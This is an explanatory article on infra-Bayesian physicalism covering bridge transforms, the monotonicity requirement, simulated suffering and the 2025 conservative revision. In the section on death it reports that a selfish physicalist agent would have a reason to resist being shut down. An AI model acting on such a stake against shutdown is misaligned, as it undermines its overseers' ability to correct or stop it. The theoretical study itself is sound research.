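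Nobody has shown that real diamonds would reliably count. Suppose the chosen theory is classical and T calculates an atom's position to ten decimal places, but the real atom's position differs at the fifth. The real diamond then doesn't record T's exact output, so the transform need not count T as realized. Kosoy and Appel propose leaving the theory incomplete, so that nature's actions cover whatever it doesn't determine. When a reader asked for evidence that incomplete models could turn rough physics into loss functions, the only support the 2021 post could offer was the parallel with the Game of Life. Until someone works out an example, diamonds simulated by running T exactly on a computer seem more likely to count than real ones.

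Theories that involve chance are a further problem, which Kosoy and Appel left open. A carbon-14 atom in a diamond has a 50 percent chance of turning into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. A program can calculate this probability, but the answer is the same whether or not the atom decays, so it doesn't determine which history is real. If T instead treats the outcome of each chance event as one of nature's actions, the definition no longer includes the probabilities. Somebody could then simulate a cloud of carbon gas, choosing the outcomes so that the atoms form a diamond, and the agent would value this as much as a diamond with an ordinary history.

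*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* deals with chance only for selfish agents, whose loss function contains no theory of physics. The probabilities are part of the hypothesis. Even for these agents, the expected loss under Definition 3.1 can differ from the textbook quantum value. The average difference per step may not shrink over time, because a single early step can affect every later loss. The paper proves that the two agree in a weaker, long-run sense when the agent can always get from any state of the environment to any other.

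### Is a simulated diamond a diamond?

An agent whose losses depend only on computations values a simulated diamond as much as a physical one. Kosoy accepted this in the interview with Filan, saying that under computationalism "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing".

Filan objected that what people want can depend on what the world consists of. Someone might want chairs if classical physics is true but sofas if quantum physics is true. Kosoy replied that, in some sense, a physicalist agent can't have such preferences. It can value classical programs that contain chairs and quantum programs that contain sofas. But if a universe runs both kinds of program, both count, and the agent can't make its preference depend on which physics is fundamental.

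Filan then compared world A, which runs on quantum mechanics and contains a computer simulating a classical world, with world B, which runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer simulating a quantum world. When Filan asked whether the loss function could not distinguish them, Kosoy said that was about right. This holds only if each simulation covers everything that happens in the other world. If the computer in world A simulates a single classical planet while world B contains billions of them, the two worlds realize different programs, so the agent can prefer one of them.

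Kosoy defended this indifference by asking whether it would matter if our world were a simulation, or if its smallest parts were strings instead of quarks. Most people would probably still care as much about trees and their friends if they learned this. This is a good argument against caring what everything is made of, but it doesn't cover every preference for the real thing over a copy. A collector who learns that a painting is a perfect copy may lose interest in it, although the copy and the original are made of the same kind of matter.

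A physicalist agent can accommodate part of the collector's preference by valuing a larger computation that includes the painter at work and the painting's later history. Simulating the canvas alone would not realize this computation, but simulating the painter's whole world would, and the agent would then have to value the simulated painting as much as the original. Anyone who still sees a difference between the two disagrees with computationalism itself, and a better loss function won't resolve that disagreement.

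### Learning about suffering without causing it

If simulated diamonds count, simulated pain does too. An agent that plans by simulating people in detail could cause suffering just by thinking, a danger that Ogren and Kosoy call mindcrime. A physicalist agent treats a program the same whether it runs in a human brain, on a distant supercomputer or in the agent's own reasoning. So if running a program raises the agent's loss, the agent has a reason not to run it, even to learn the result. The 2021 theory does not allow loss functions of this kind, but the 2025 revision does.

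Suppose an agent has to design the exits of a theater and wants to know how a crowd would behave in a fire. Without a model, the expected loss from a poor design is 0.20. A crude model that treats people as moving dots reduces this to 0.12. A detailed simulation of 500 terrified people would reduce it to 0.10, but their terror would add 0.30, for a total of 0.40, so the agent uses the crude model.

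The manifest facts can represent this compromise. Suppose the program for one person's detailed response has 1,000 possible outputs, and the crude model rules out 950 of them. Then α still contains computational universes with each of the other 50 outputs, so the program is only partially realized. The agent has learned something useful about the response without making the full response manifest.

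A program with two possible outputs allows no such middle ground, because ruling out one output fixes the other. Designers would therefore have to link the loss to the detailed program rather than to a yes-or-no question such as whether the person would scream. Otherwise the agent could not conclude that a fire is frightening without counting that conclusion as harm.

Under the transform, whether a program counts as realized also does not depend on how its result was obtained. If the agent found the person's exact response by a mathematical shortcut, without going through the person's thoughts step by step, its record of that response would still make the program count as realized. Someone who believes that suffering depends on the process rather than a record of the result would say that the theory wrongly implies harm here.

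This caution might keep an agent from learning, so Ogren and Kosoy suggest that the agent could ignore such harm on a single trusted computer. But then suffering simulated on that computer would not affect the agent's decisions.

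## Why must more computation never be worse?

An agent that uses the original bridge transform can't act on a wish to avoid simulating suffering, because its loss can never rise when more computational facts become manifest. Kosoy told Filan that this monotonicity requirement was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory. The requirement is an unintended result of how Kosoy and Appel's transform treats programs that leave no visible trace, combined with the rule that the agent plans for the worst case.

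### Never sure that a program isn't running

A lamp that copies a program's output shows that the universe runs the program, but cutting the wire does not show that the universe doesn't run it. Proposition 2.4 of the 2021 post generalizes this. If β is a smaller set of computational universes than α and still contains γ, then moving some of the weight of any member of Br(Θ) from (γ, α, x) to (γ, β, x) gives another member of Br(Θ). Mathematicians call this downward closure.

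The proof uses the two conditions in Definition 1.1. The consistency condition still holds because β contains γ. The remapping condition also holds, because a smaller set excludes more computational universes, so each function s deletes at least as much weight as before. The remaining contribution is no larger than one Θ already contains, so it is also in Θ.

If β shrinks until it contains only γ, the world records the output of every program. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out, every hypothesis produced by the original transform therefore allows that the universe might run every program.

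Kosoy and Appel accepted this because they wanted the transform to respect refinement, for example from a description in terms of tennis balls to one in terms of atoms. Suppose one hypothesis covers only the lamp with the cut wire, and a finer one also includes the computer chip's temperature, which is higher when the output is 1. Under the finer hypothesis, the program is realized, so α is {0} or {1}. By Proposition 2.10, removing the temperature must give a result the coarser hypothesis already allows. The coarser hypothesis must therefore allow {0} and {1}, and can't require {0, 1}.

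There could always be another level of physical detail. Kosoy told Filan that, for all a physicalist agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields might encode large numbers of suffering people.

### A wish that changes nothing

Suppose an agent's loss is 1 if a program is realized and 0 if it is not. If the lamp's wire is intact, the program is certainly realized and the loss is 1. If the agent cuts the wire, the transform allows the program to be unrealized, with loss 0, but also allows it to be realized with probability 1. The agent uses the worst case, so the loss is still 1.

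An agent with the opposite wish does not have this difficulty. The table includes the lamp that depends only partly on the output. For that lamp, the program is realized with probability at least 0.3.

| Lamp | Worst-case loss if the agent wants the program to run | Worst-case loss if the agent wants it not to run |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | 0 | 1 |
| Depends partly on the output | 0.7 | 1 |
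| Has a cut wire | 1 | 1 |

The last column is constant, so the wish that the program not run can't affect any decision.

Proposition 3.1 extends this to every loss function. For any L, define

L^max(γ, α) = max of L(γ, β) over all sets β that contain γ and lie within α.

L^max(γ, α) is the highest loss that could result if the world records at least as much as α says. If Λ is the agent's belief about pairs (γ, α), then Λ(L) = Λ(L^max). The right side can't be smaller, because L^max is never below L. It can't be larger either, because Λ is downward closed, so the worst case in Λ(L) already includes moving the weight on each pair (γ, α) to the β with the highest loss among those that record at least as much as α.

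L^max always satisfies the monotonicity requirement:

L(γ, β) ≤ L(γ, α) whenever β contains γ and lies within α.

A smaller set means that the world records more, so under the inequality, the loss stays the same or falls as computation increases. Kosoy and Appel concluded that one might as well require L to satisfy the inequality from the start.

Both sides of the inequality have the same γ, so the agent can still prefer one output of a program to another, though it can't prefer that the output go unrecorded. For example, it can prefer that a program representing a person's day end with the person content rather than in tears.

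### Two rooms

A reader of the 2021 post asked what the requirement meant without the symbols, and Kosoy answered that, roughly speaking, the more computations the universe runs, the better. The reader then wondered whether this set a baseline, to which the agent added its particular likes and dislikes. Kosoy replied that it was only an inequality and gave a small example. A selfish agent with no memory can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the agent's program on red, on green, on both or on neither. The requirement then consists of four inequalities:

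- L(neither) ≥ L(red only)
- L(neither) ≥ L(green only)
- L(red only) ≥ L(both)
- L(green only) ≥ L(both)

"Neither" must be the worst case and "both" the best, although ties are possible. The inequalities don't determine which room is better, and the agent can have any loss function that satisfies them.

Suppose a designer wants an agent that likes green rooms and would rather not exist than see a red one. The designer assigns the losses in the second column below. Suppose also that G(red) outputs 0 and G(green) outputs 1, so γ is 01. If we leave aside partial and entangled facts, as Kosoy did, Proposition 3.1 gives the last column.

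| Inputs on which the universe runs G | Loss the designer wrote | Manifest facts α | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | {00, 01, 10, 11} | 1 |
| Red only | 1 | {00, 01} | 1 |
| Green only | 0 | {01, 11} | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | {01} | 0.6 |

The agent still tries to get into a green room, because a red room does it no good. But it no longer counts seeing red as bad, so it is indifferent between seeing only a red room and not existing, and it has no reason to prevent a second copy from seeing red.

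### Nothing is worse than nothing

If the world records nothing about any program, α is the whole of Γ. This set contains every other possible α, so its loss is at least as high as that of any other α with the same γ. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst outcome, or tied for worst.

For a selfish agent, only the realized histories of its own program matter, so death is the worst outcome. The selfish loss function in the 2021 post reflects this by giving a life that stops early the loss of its worst continuation. Kosoy and Appel noted that such an agent would have a reason to resist being shut down, and that extra copies of itself could never make things worse for it. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and extra copies of the part of the world it cares about can never make things worse.

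Adding a world that has no contact with this one can only add manifest facts, so it can never raise the loss, however miserable the new world's inhabitants are. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a happy person and the other a person who wishes not to exist. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent can't welcome the first and object to the second.

Most people would object to the second. They can imagine a life so painful that it would be better if nobody lived it, and a world of such lives that would be worse than an empty one. Kosoy and Appel accepted that humans arguably have such preferences and that these preferences seem coherent.

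The requirement still permits many everyday preferences, because it applies to two outcomes only if one includes all the manifest facts of the other. A patient who chooses a general anesthetic is choosing between a life with an hour of agony and one without it. Each life contains histories that the other lacks, so a selfish physicalist agent can prefer the anesthetic. It could not prefer dying on the operating table to living through the agony.

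### Can the conflict be explained away?

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the requirement, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to think of their minds as ordinary parts of the universe, and people took many centuries to start doing so. Human values might then require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an extra rule that predicts which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

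This could explain some attitudes toward one's own death, which may depend on a sense that the self is special. It does less to explain concern for others. Someone can accept that every mind is a computation and still not want anyone to run the computation of a person being tortured. Computationalism makes that wish more reasonable, since it implies that the simulated person really suffers.

In a comment on the page where Kosoy later reviewed the post, a reader suggested an evolutionary explanation for why people sometimes prefer not existing. Severe suffering usually signaled a serious threat to survival and reproduction, so evolution made people want to avoid it almost no matter what, and the preference is a side effect. The reader called this "pretty handwave-y". Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake, because evolution also produced people's love for their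 children.

Another response is that something is wrong with the formalism. Kosoy and Appel knew they could easily avoid the requirement by keeping only those members of Br(Θ) that record as little as possible. They rejected this because the transform would no longer respect refinement, which they expected to harm the agent's ability to learn. That was a guess, since they had no theorems about learning for either version at the time. The 2025 revision adopts this restriction on Br(Θ).

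The third response is that an agent may not be certain that death ends its existence. It has never died, so it can't learn from experience what its own death will be like. If its prior rules nothing out, it will continue to exist in some form under some of its hypotheses. Death then looks slightly better than the worst case, and an apparent preference for death might be a tendency not to believe in it.

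For example, suppose that staying alive has a loss of 0.95 and true death a loss of 1, but the agent gives a weight of 0.1 to a hypothesis in which dying leads to a pleasant afterlife with a loss of 0.2. The expected loss of dying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the agent chooses to die, as a person in great pain might. If the weight falls to 0.05, the expected loss of dying rises to 0.96 and the agent chooses to live. But a person who wants the pain to end would not change their mind on learning that there is no afterlife, and might find the news reassuring. So the response can reproduce the choice, but it gets the reason wrong. It is even less plausible for unselfish preferences, because an agent that wanted to prevent a simulation of torture would have to expect that preventing it might cause something good to run instead.

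The last response is to accept the consequences. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues strongly against this. In its main example, an agent can create a new person and torture them for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain enormous numbers of exact copies of this person suffering the same torture. It makes no such assumption about the ice cream, because extra copies of a pleasant event would be an improvement.

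The argument also assumes that the badness of torturing identical copies grows more slowly than their number. If the badness of n copies is log₂(1 + n), the first copy adds 1. If 10^30 copies already exist, one more adds about 10^−30, which is less than the value of an ice cream. Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't count copies, so the extra copy adds nothing.

A Bayesian agent with the same view of copies might also think that a very large universe already contains this torture. But it would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so it would have no reason to discount only the torture. The post concludes that the problem lies in infra-Bayesianism, not only in its physicalist version.

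Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. The physicalist theory makes this assumption because of its mathematical benefits under refinement, and nobody knows whether learning requires it. The reply seems to answer the broader charge, because a Cartesian hypothesis can limit what happens out of sight. But a physicalist agent that uses the original transform would still accept the offer.

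None of the four responses shows that an agent can hold ordinary moral views without wanting some programs not to run. About a year after the 2021 post, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences "the strongest objection to this formalism". Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, though infra-Bayesian physicalism remained Kosoy's best guess about how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it.

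### Would such an AI still serve its user?

Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm the requirement would do in practice. They imagined an AI that has learned its user's loss function, which depends on the history of a grid of cells. The AI acts on the physicalist version of that function, in which the best real patch of history determines the loss. They argued that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to optimal for the user.

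One reason is opportunity cost. Suppose a computer can simulate either happy people or miserable people. The user values the first simulation at +10 and the second at −10, while the AI values them at +10 and 0. Both would run the happy simulation. The difference matters only when the AI has to choose between something bad and nothing, or when something bad comes with something good.

In the most extreme case, the only options are the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse. The user would choose destruction, but the AI never would. Kosoy and Appel replied that if only these options are left, something has probably gone terribly wrong already. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* partly supported this, noting that environments worse than a wasteland almost never arise by chance and that somebody has to design them, as in war. But the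 reader considered a decision theory that misjudges such environments extremely dangerous. For example, random meteorite strikes would improve a minefield, but an agent that always expects the worst intuitively expects random changes to do harm.

Kosoy and Appel's other case is an AI that creates several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. They saw little incentive for this, with one exception. Suppose an AI serves both Alice and Bob. In a shared world, each would have a loss of 0.3, for a total of 0.6. The AI could instead build a separate world for each person. Since only the best world counts for each person, it would then calculate a loss of 0.1 for each and a total of 0.2. But Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. If Bob's true loss is then 0.7, the real total is 0.8, which is worse than the shared world's 0.6.

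Ordinary design problems also create an incentive to simulate people in detail. In the example of the theater exits, simulating 500 terrified people led to a slightly better design than the crude model did. An AI that had a fast computer and couldn't count their terror as a loss would run that simulation, even without a catastrophe or a dispute between users. The claim about "all probable scenarios" is therefore too optimistic for an AI that can simulate people in detail, though Kosoy and Appel did warn that there could easily be failures they had overlooked.

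They suggested that the problem might be milder if the AI never had to learn the user's loss function, for example if it learned to imitate people instead. Learning the function adds another difficulty, because the AI may misread what the user wants. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises this concern about a protocol that Kosoy proposed after the 2021 post, in which an AI infers its user's goals from what the user did before the AI existed. The user has ordinary moral intuitions about computations, but the AI can only attribute to the user goals that the theory allows.

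Suppose the user once shut down a simulation because the characters in it seemed to be in pain. The AI can't consider that the user wanted the program not to run, so it might conclude that the user was saving electricity and restart the simulation once electricity was cheap. According to the critique, an ad hoc change probably couldn't fix this, and a theoretical breakthrough is needed.

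## Can the monotonicity requirement be dropped, and at what price?

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a version of the theory without the monotonicity requirement, using mathematics by Kosoy. Its full definition, the conservative bridge transform, builds on a restriction that Kosoy and Appel had rejected in 2021, which keeps only the members of Br(Θ) that record as little as possible. Kosoy informally interprets the transform to mean that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

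### Beliefs that can rule a program out

The 2025 version first defines which beliefs about programs make sense, whether or not they come from a theory of physics. A computationalist hypothesis, Λ, is an ultracontribution on pairs (γ, α) that meets two conditions:

1. Consistency: Λ gives weight to (γ, α) only if γ is in α.
2. Remapping: take any member of Λ and any function s from Γ to Γ. Moving the weight at each pair (γ, α) to (s(γ), α), and deleting it if s(γ) is outside α, gives another member of Λ.

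Suppose a program can output 1, 2 or 3, and Λ allows output 1 together with α = {1, 2, 3}. Nothing in the world then records the output, so by the second condition Λ must also allow outputs 2 and 3. If α is {1}, Λ need not allow them. An agent can therefore be certain of a result only if something in the universe has computed it.

The second condition also restricts beliefs about which programs run. For example, if a computer runs program B only when program A outputs 1, then whether B runs is a record of A's output, so A must be running too. If A has more than two possible outputs, it may be only partially realized, because the record might show only whether the output was 1.

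Computationalist hypotheses include beliefs that the original transform can't produce. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, one such hypothesis consists of all contributions on the pairs (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). Under this hypothesis, the program certainly isn't realized. The original transform would always add the pairs (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), in which the program is realized.

Mixing several computationalist hypotheses with ordinary prior weights gives another computationalist hypothesis. An agent with a prior over hypotheses needs this property. The intersection of several computationalist hypotheses is also a computationalist hypothesis. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats these properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

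### Four steps from physics to programs

The conservative bridge transform, written CBr(Θ), starts from the original Br(Θ) and changes it in four steps:

1. Keep only the maximal members. One member ranks above another if you can turn the lower one into the higher one by enlarging α, adding weight, or both. A member is maximal if no other member ranks above it.
2. Apply every function s to every maximal member, deleting weight wherever s(γ) is outside α, and add the results to the set.
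3. Add every mixture of these members and every limit of such mixtures.
4. Add every smaller contribution.

The first step removes the possibility that programs run without leaving a trace. The second is included because the maximal members alone might not meet the remapping condition, and the last two turn the set into an ultracontribution.

ω₂ ranks at least as high as ω₁ if ω₁(f) ≤ ω₂(f) for every non-negative function f that never decreases as α grows. Here ω(f) is the sum of f over all triples (γ, α, x), weighted by ω.

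CBr(Θ), with the physical states dropped, is always a computationalist hypothesis (Proposition 2 of the 2025 post). The transform is also idempotent (Proposition 3). If the agent starts with a computationalist hypothesis and uses its manifest facts as the physical states, the transform returns the same hypothesis. It follows that every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of some physicalist hypothesis (Corollary 1), so the two conditions and the four steps describe exactly the same beliefs.

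### An agent that wants a program not to run

In the example of the lamp that is off with probability 0.7 if a program's output is 0 and 0.4 if the output is 1, suppose an agent's loss is 1 if the program is realized and 0 if it isn't. The agent's worst-case loss under the original transform was 1.

The obvious guess for the conservative transform is 0.3, the program's minimum probability of being realized, and this is correct for members whose weights sum to one. When such a member is maximal, as much weight as possible has α = {0, 1}, and exactly 0.3 is left over. However, the definition also keeps maximal members with missing weight, and one of them has a higher loss:

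| Output | Manifest facts α | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 1} | On | 0.30 |
| 1 | {0, 1} | Off | 0.20 |
| 0 | {0} | Off | 0.35 |

This member gives each output a share of one half, so its weights of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20 are half of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Swapping the outputs shows why it is maximal. The swap moves the 0.30 in the first row to output 0 with the lamp on, where Θ allows that much only if output 0 has the entire share and output 1 has none. If part of the third row had α = {0, 1}, the swap would move that part to output 1, which is now excluded. The third row must therefore keep α = {0}, and no weight can be added anywhere else.

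This member of CBr(Θ) assigns weight 0.35 to the program being realized, and no other member assigns more, so the worst-case loss is 0.35. The extra 0.05 looks like a side effect of how the definition treats missing weight, since it would disappear if the first step kept only members whose weights sum to one.

| Lamp | Worst-case loss, original transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
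|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | 1 | 1 |
| Depends partly on the output | 1 | 0.35 |
| Has a cut wire | 1 | 0 |

The agent now has a reason to cut the wire, which it didn't have before.

An agent whose loss satisfies the old monotonicity requirement behaves as it did under the original transform, so the revision changes the behavior only of agents that the 2021 theory excluded. The agent's loss never falls when α grows, so its worst case is always a maximal member, and both transforms include every maximal member. The agent's behavior also stays the same when it takes its own policy into account, under either the naive or the fair counterfactual.

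### New preferences, including about copies

The agent that likes green rooms and would rather not exist than see a red one can now have that preference, because it acts on the losses its designer wrote. A designer could also give a selfish agent a moderate loss for being shut down, so that it no longer treats shutdown as the worst outcome.

Without the monotonicity requirement, a selfish agent can also care about copies other than its best-off one. In the example of the three evenings, it could use the average of the two copies' losses, 1/2, or the worst-off copy's loss, 2/3, instead of the best-off copy's 1/3. The requirement excluded both rules because adding an unhappy copy can raise the loss. Copies with identical histories still count only once under all of these rules.

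The theory leaves this choice to designers. For example, an agent that minimizes its average loss would have a reason to prevent a copy with a loss of 2/3 from existing, even if that copy's life were worth living. Philosophers have long debated the same problem with average happiness.

The revision also answers the argument about torture and ice cream, because under the conservative transform a hypothesis about quarks does not imply hidden simulations of torture unless its physics depends on their outputs. An agent that infers a user's goals can also consider that the user may have shut down a simulation because its characters were suffering.

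### When learning adds possibilities

Without the monotonicity requirement, a more informative hypothesis can allow something that a less informative one excluded. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. One can think of the computational universes as the two possible outputs of a program in a physical universe that contains only a rock.

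| What the agent knows | Original transform allows | Conservative transform allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the output | Realized or not realized | Not realized |
| The output is 1 | Realized | Realized |

When the agent learns the program's output, the original transform narrows two possibilities to one, while the conservative transform replaces one certainty with its opposite, even though the rock is the same. If the agent dislikes the program, its worst-case loss under the conservative transform therefore rises from 0 to 1. Under the original transform, a more informative hypothesis can never have a higher worst-case loss.

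Adding physical detail can have the same effect. If a hypothesis describes only the lamp with the cut wire, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't realized. Adding the chip's temperature, which depends on the output, makes the program certainly realized. Dropping the temperature afterwards still leaves the program realized, which the coarser hypothesis had excluded.

Kosoy and Appel expected in 2021 that this would damage learning. Nobody has shown whether it does, because there are still no regret bounds for physicalist agents under either transform. Kosoy's later definition of physicalist learning allows losses that violate the monotonicity requirement.

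Kosoy thinks that part of the original problem remains. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that a program is not running, which limits the possible guarantees about learning. Suppose an agent dislikes the program and can either cut the lamp's wire, which adds no loss, or destroy the chip, which adds a loss of 0.05. If the hypothesis that includes the temperature has a prior weight of 0.1, cutting the wire leaves an expected loss of 0.1, so the agent destroys the chip. If the weight is 0.02, cutting the wire is better.

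Watching the lamp can't settle the matter, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about it. A thermometer could show that the program is running, but if it showed no difference in temperature, some smaller feature of the chip might still depend on the output. The prior therefore has to settle some of these questions permanently. This improves on the original transform, which would have given the agent no reason to do either, but a poorly chosen prior could make an agent ignore real suffering.

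### Could axioms pick out one transform?

A proof that only one bridge transform has all the desirable properties, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists as an open problem, might confirm one of the existing definitions or lead to a better one. The example of the rock shows that no transform can have all three of these properties:

- If the agent knows nothing about the output and there is only one physical state, the program is certainly not realized.
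- Every result is a computationalist hypothesis, and the transform leaves beliefs about programs and physics unchanged.
- A more informative hypothesis never adds possibilities.

The second property requires an agent that knows the output is 1 to consider the program realized. The first property prevents the less informed agent from considering it realized, so the third property fails. The original transform lacks the first property, and the conservative transform lacks the third.

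Anyone listing axioms will therefore have to choose between them. The first is hard to give up if some programs are better left unrun, while the case for the third rests mostly on mathematical convenience and an expected benefit for learning. Unless somebody proves that benefit, the conservative transform seems the better choice for an agent meant to share human values.

Kosoy has also sketched another way to drop the monotonicity requirement, which applies if humans are Cartesian agents. An AI would regard itself as an ordinary part of the universe but give its user a special status. Each hypothesis would include a translation from physical states into the user's actions and observations, and the user's program would have to produce those actions. The AI's loss could then depend on the user's history in any way.

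Kosoy called such agents "transcartesian". This freedom requires extra bits, because the translation is a bridge rule for the user. Simulators in a simpler universe could again gain an advantage by making the user's experiences easy to locate. Kosoy argued that this would not set the AI against its user, since the user should find the same simulation hypothesis convincing. That argument holds only if the user reasons with a similar prior, and many people would dismiss the hypothesis without calculating its probability.

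### Redoing the quantum mechanics

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the theory's most developed application to physics, uses the original transform. Several of its proofs depend on monotonicity, so its results may not hold under the revised transform.

The paper's toy universe consists of a quantum system and an agent with a memory tape. At each of a finite number of steps, the agent makes a fixed measurement of the system, records the result and performs one of finitely many actions. For each policy, the Born rule (the standard formula for turning a quantum state into probabilities) gives the probabilities of the outcomes of every possible measurement on the whole universe, including the agent. The hypothesis includes Knightian uncertainty about the policy and all correlations between measurements.

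For example, an agent measures a quantum bit that is equally likely to give 0 or 1, and then takes action A or B. Its four policies are AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is the action after a 0 and the second is the action after a 1. An outsider could measure whether the universe is in the state that AA produces, the state that BB produces, or neither:

| Result of the outside measurement | AA | AB | BA | BB |
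|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state that AA produces | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The state that BB produces | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Suppose the agent follows AA, so that the first result is certain. If no copy of the agent saw a 0, the world doesn't record what the agent would do after a 0, so α must contain BA or BB. The remapping condition limits the weight of α containing BA to 1/4, and α can't contain BB at all. The probability that no copy saw a 0 is therefore at most 1/4, compared with the textbook value of 1/2.

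By the same argument, the probability that no copy saw a 1 is at most 1/4. So the universe contains both copies with probability at least 1/2. In this sense the theory is a many-worlds interpretation, though it assigns probabilities to which worlds exist and doesn't require all of them to exist.

Theorem 4.19 limits how far the theory can depart from the textbook. If p is the textbook probability of an event, the highest probability that no copy of the agent sees it lies between

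1 − √(1 − (1 − p)²) and 1 − p.

The limits are about 0.86 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, and about 0.00005 and 0.01 for p = 0.99. For p = 0.5 they are 0.13 and 0.5, and the quantum bit reaches the lower limit once the hypothesis includes all possible measurements.

This difference affects the loss a selfish agent expects. If seeing a 0 has a loss of 0 and seeing a 1 has a loss of 1, the textbook expected loss is 0.5. The physicalist agent's is 0.13, because its loss is that of its best-off copy. Averaging over copies might bring the two closer, but the original transform didn't allow it.

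The paper also considers Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. On the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement makes the quantum state collapse to match the result. A friend who assumes a collapse expects each of Wigner's two possible results with probability 1/2, while Wigner, who assumes no collapse, is certain of one of them. In the paper's version, the friend wants to prevent one of Wigner's results, and the best policy depends on whether the friend assumes a collapse. The physicalist calculation gives the policy that is best without a collapse.

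In a later review, Kosoy called the application a "milestone result" but noted that somebody still has to recheck it for the non-monotonic version. Part of the result should still hold, since for any finite collection of measurements, the highest probability that no copy sees an event is the same under both transforms. This is because enlarging α can only make it easier for an event to go unseen.

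The step from finite collections to all measurements no longer works, because it keeps only what the separate results have in common. Under the conservative transform, measuring something unrelated to the agent implies that the agent's program isn't realized, while reading the agent's memory tape implies that it is. These two results share only the zero-weight contribution, so the definition must be replaced.

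A successful replacement could also improve on the original result. Suppose the agent measures 10,000 such quantum bits. The textbook probability that fewer than 48 percent or more than 52 percent come out as 1 is about 0.00006. The theorem shows that a copy with results inside that range almost certainly exists, and that the theory allows a universe in which, with probability of at least about 0.99, no copy gets results outside it. The theorem can't guarantee such a universe, because the original transform can never rule out a copy with a given history. Only a transform that can establish that a program isn't running could do that.
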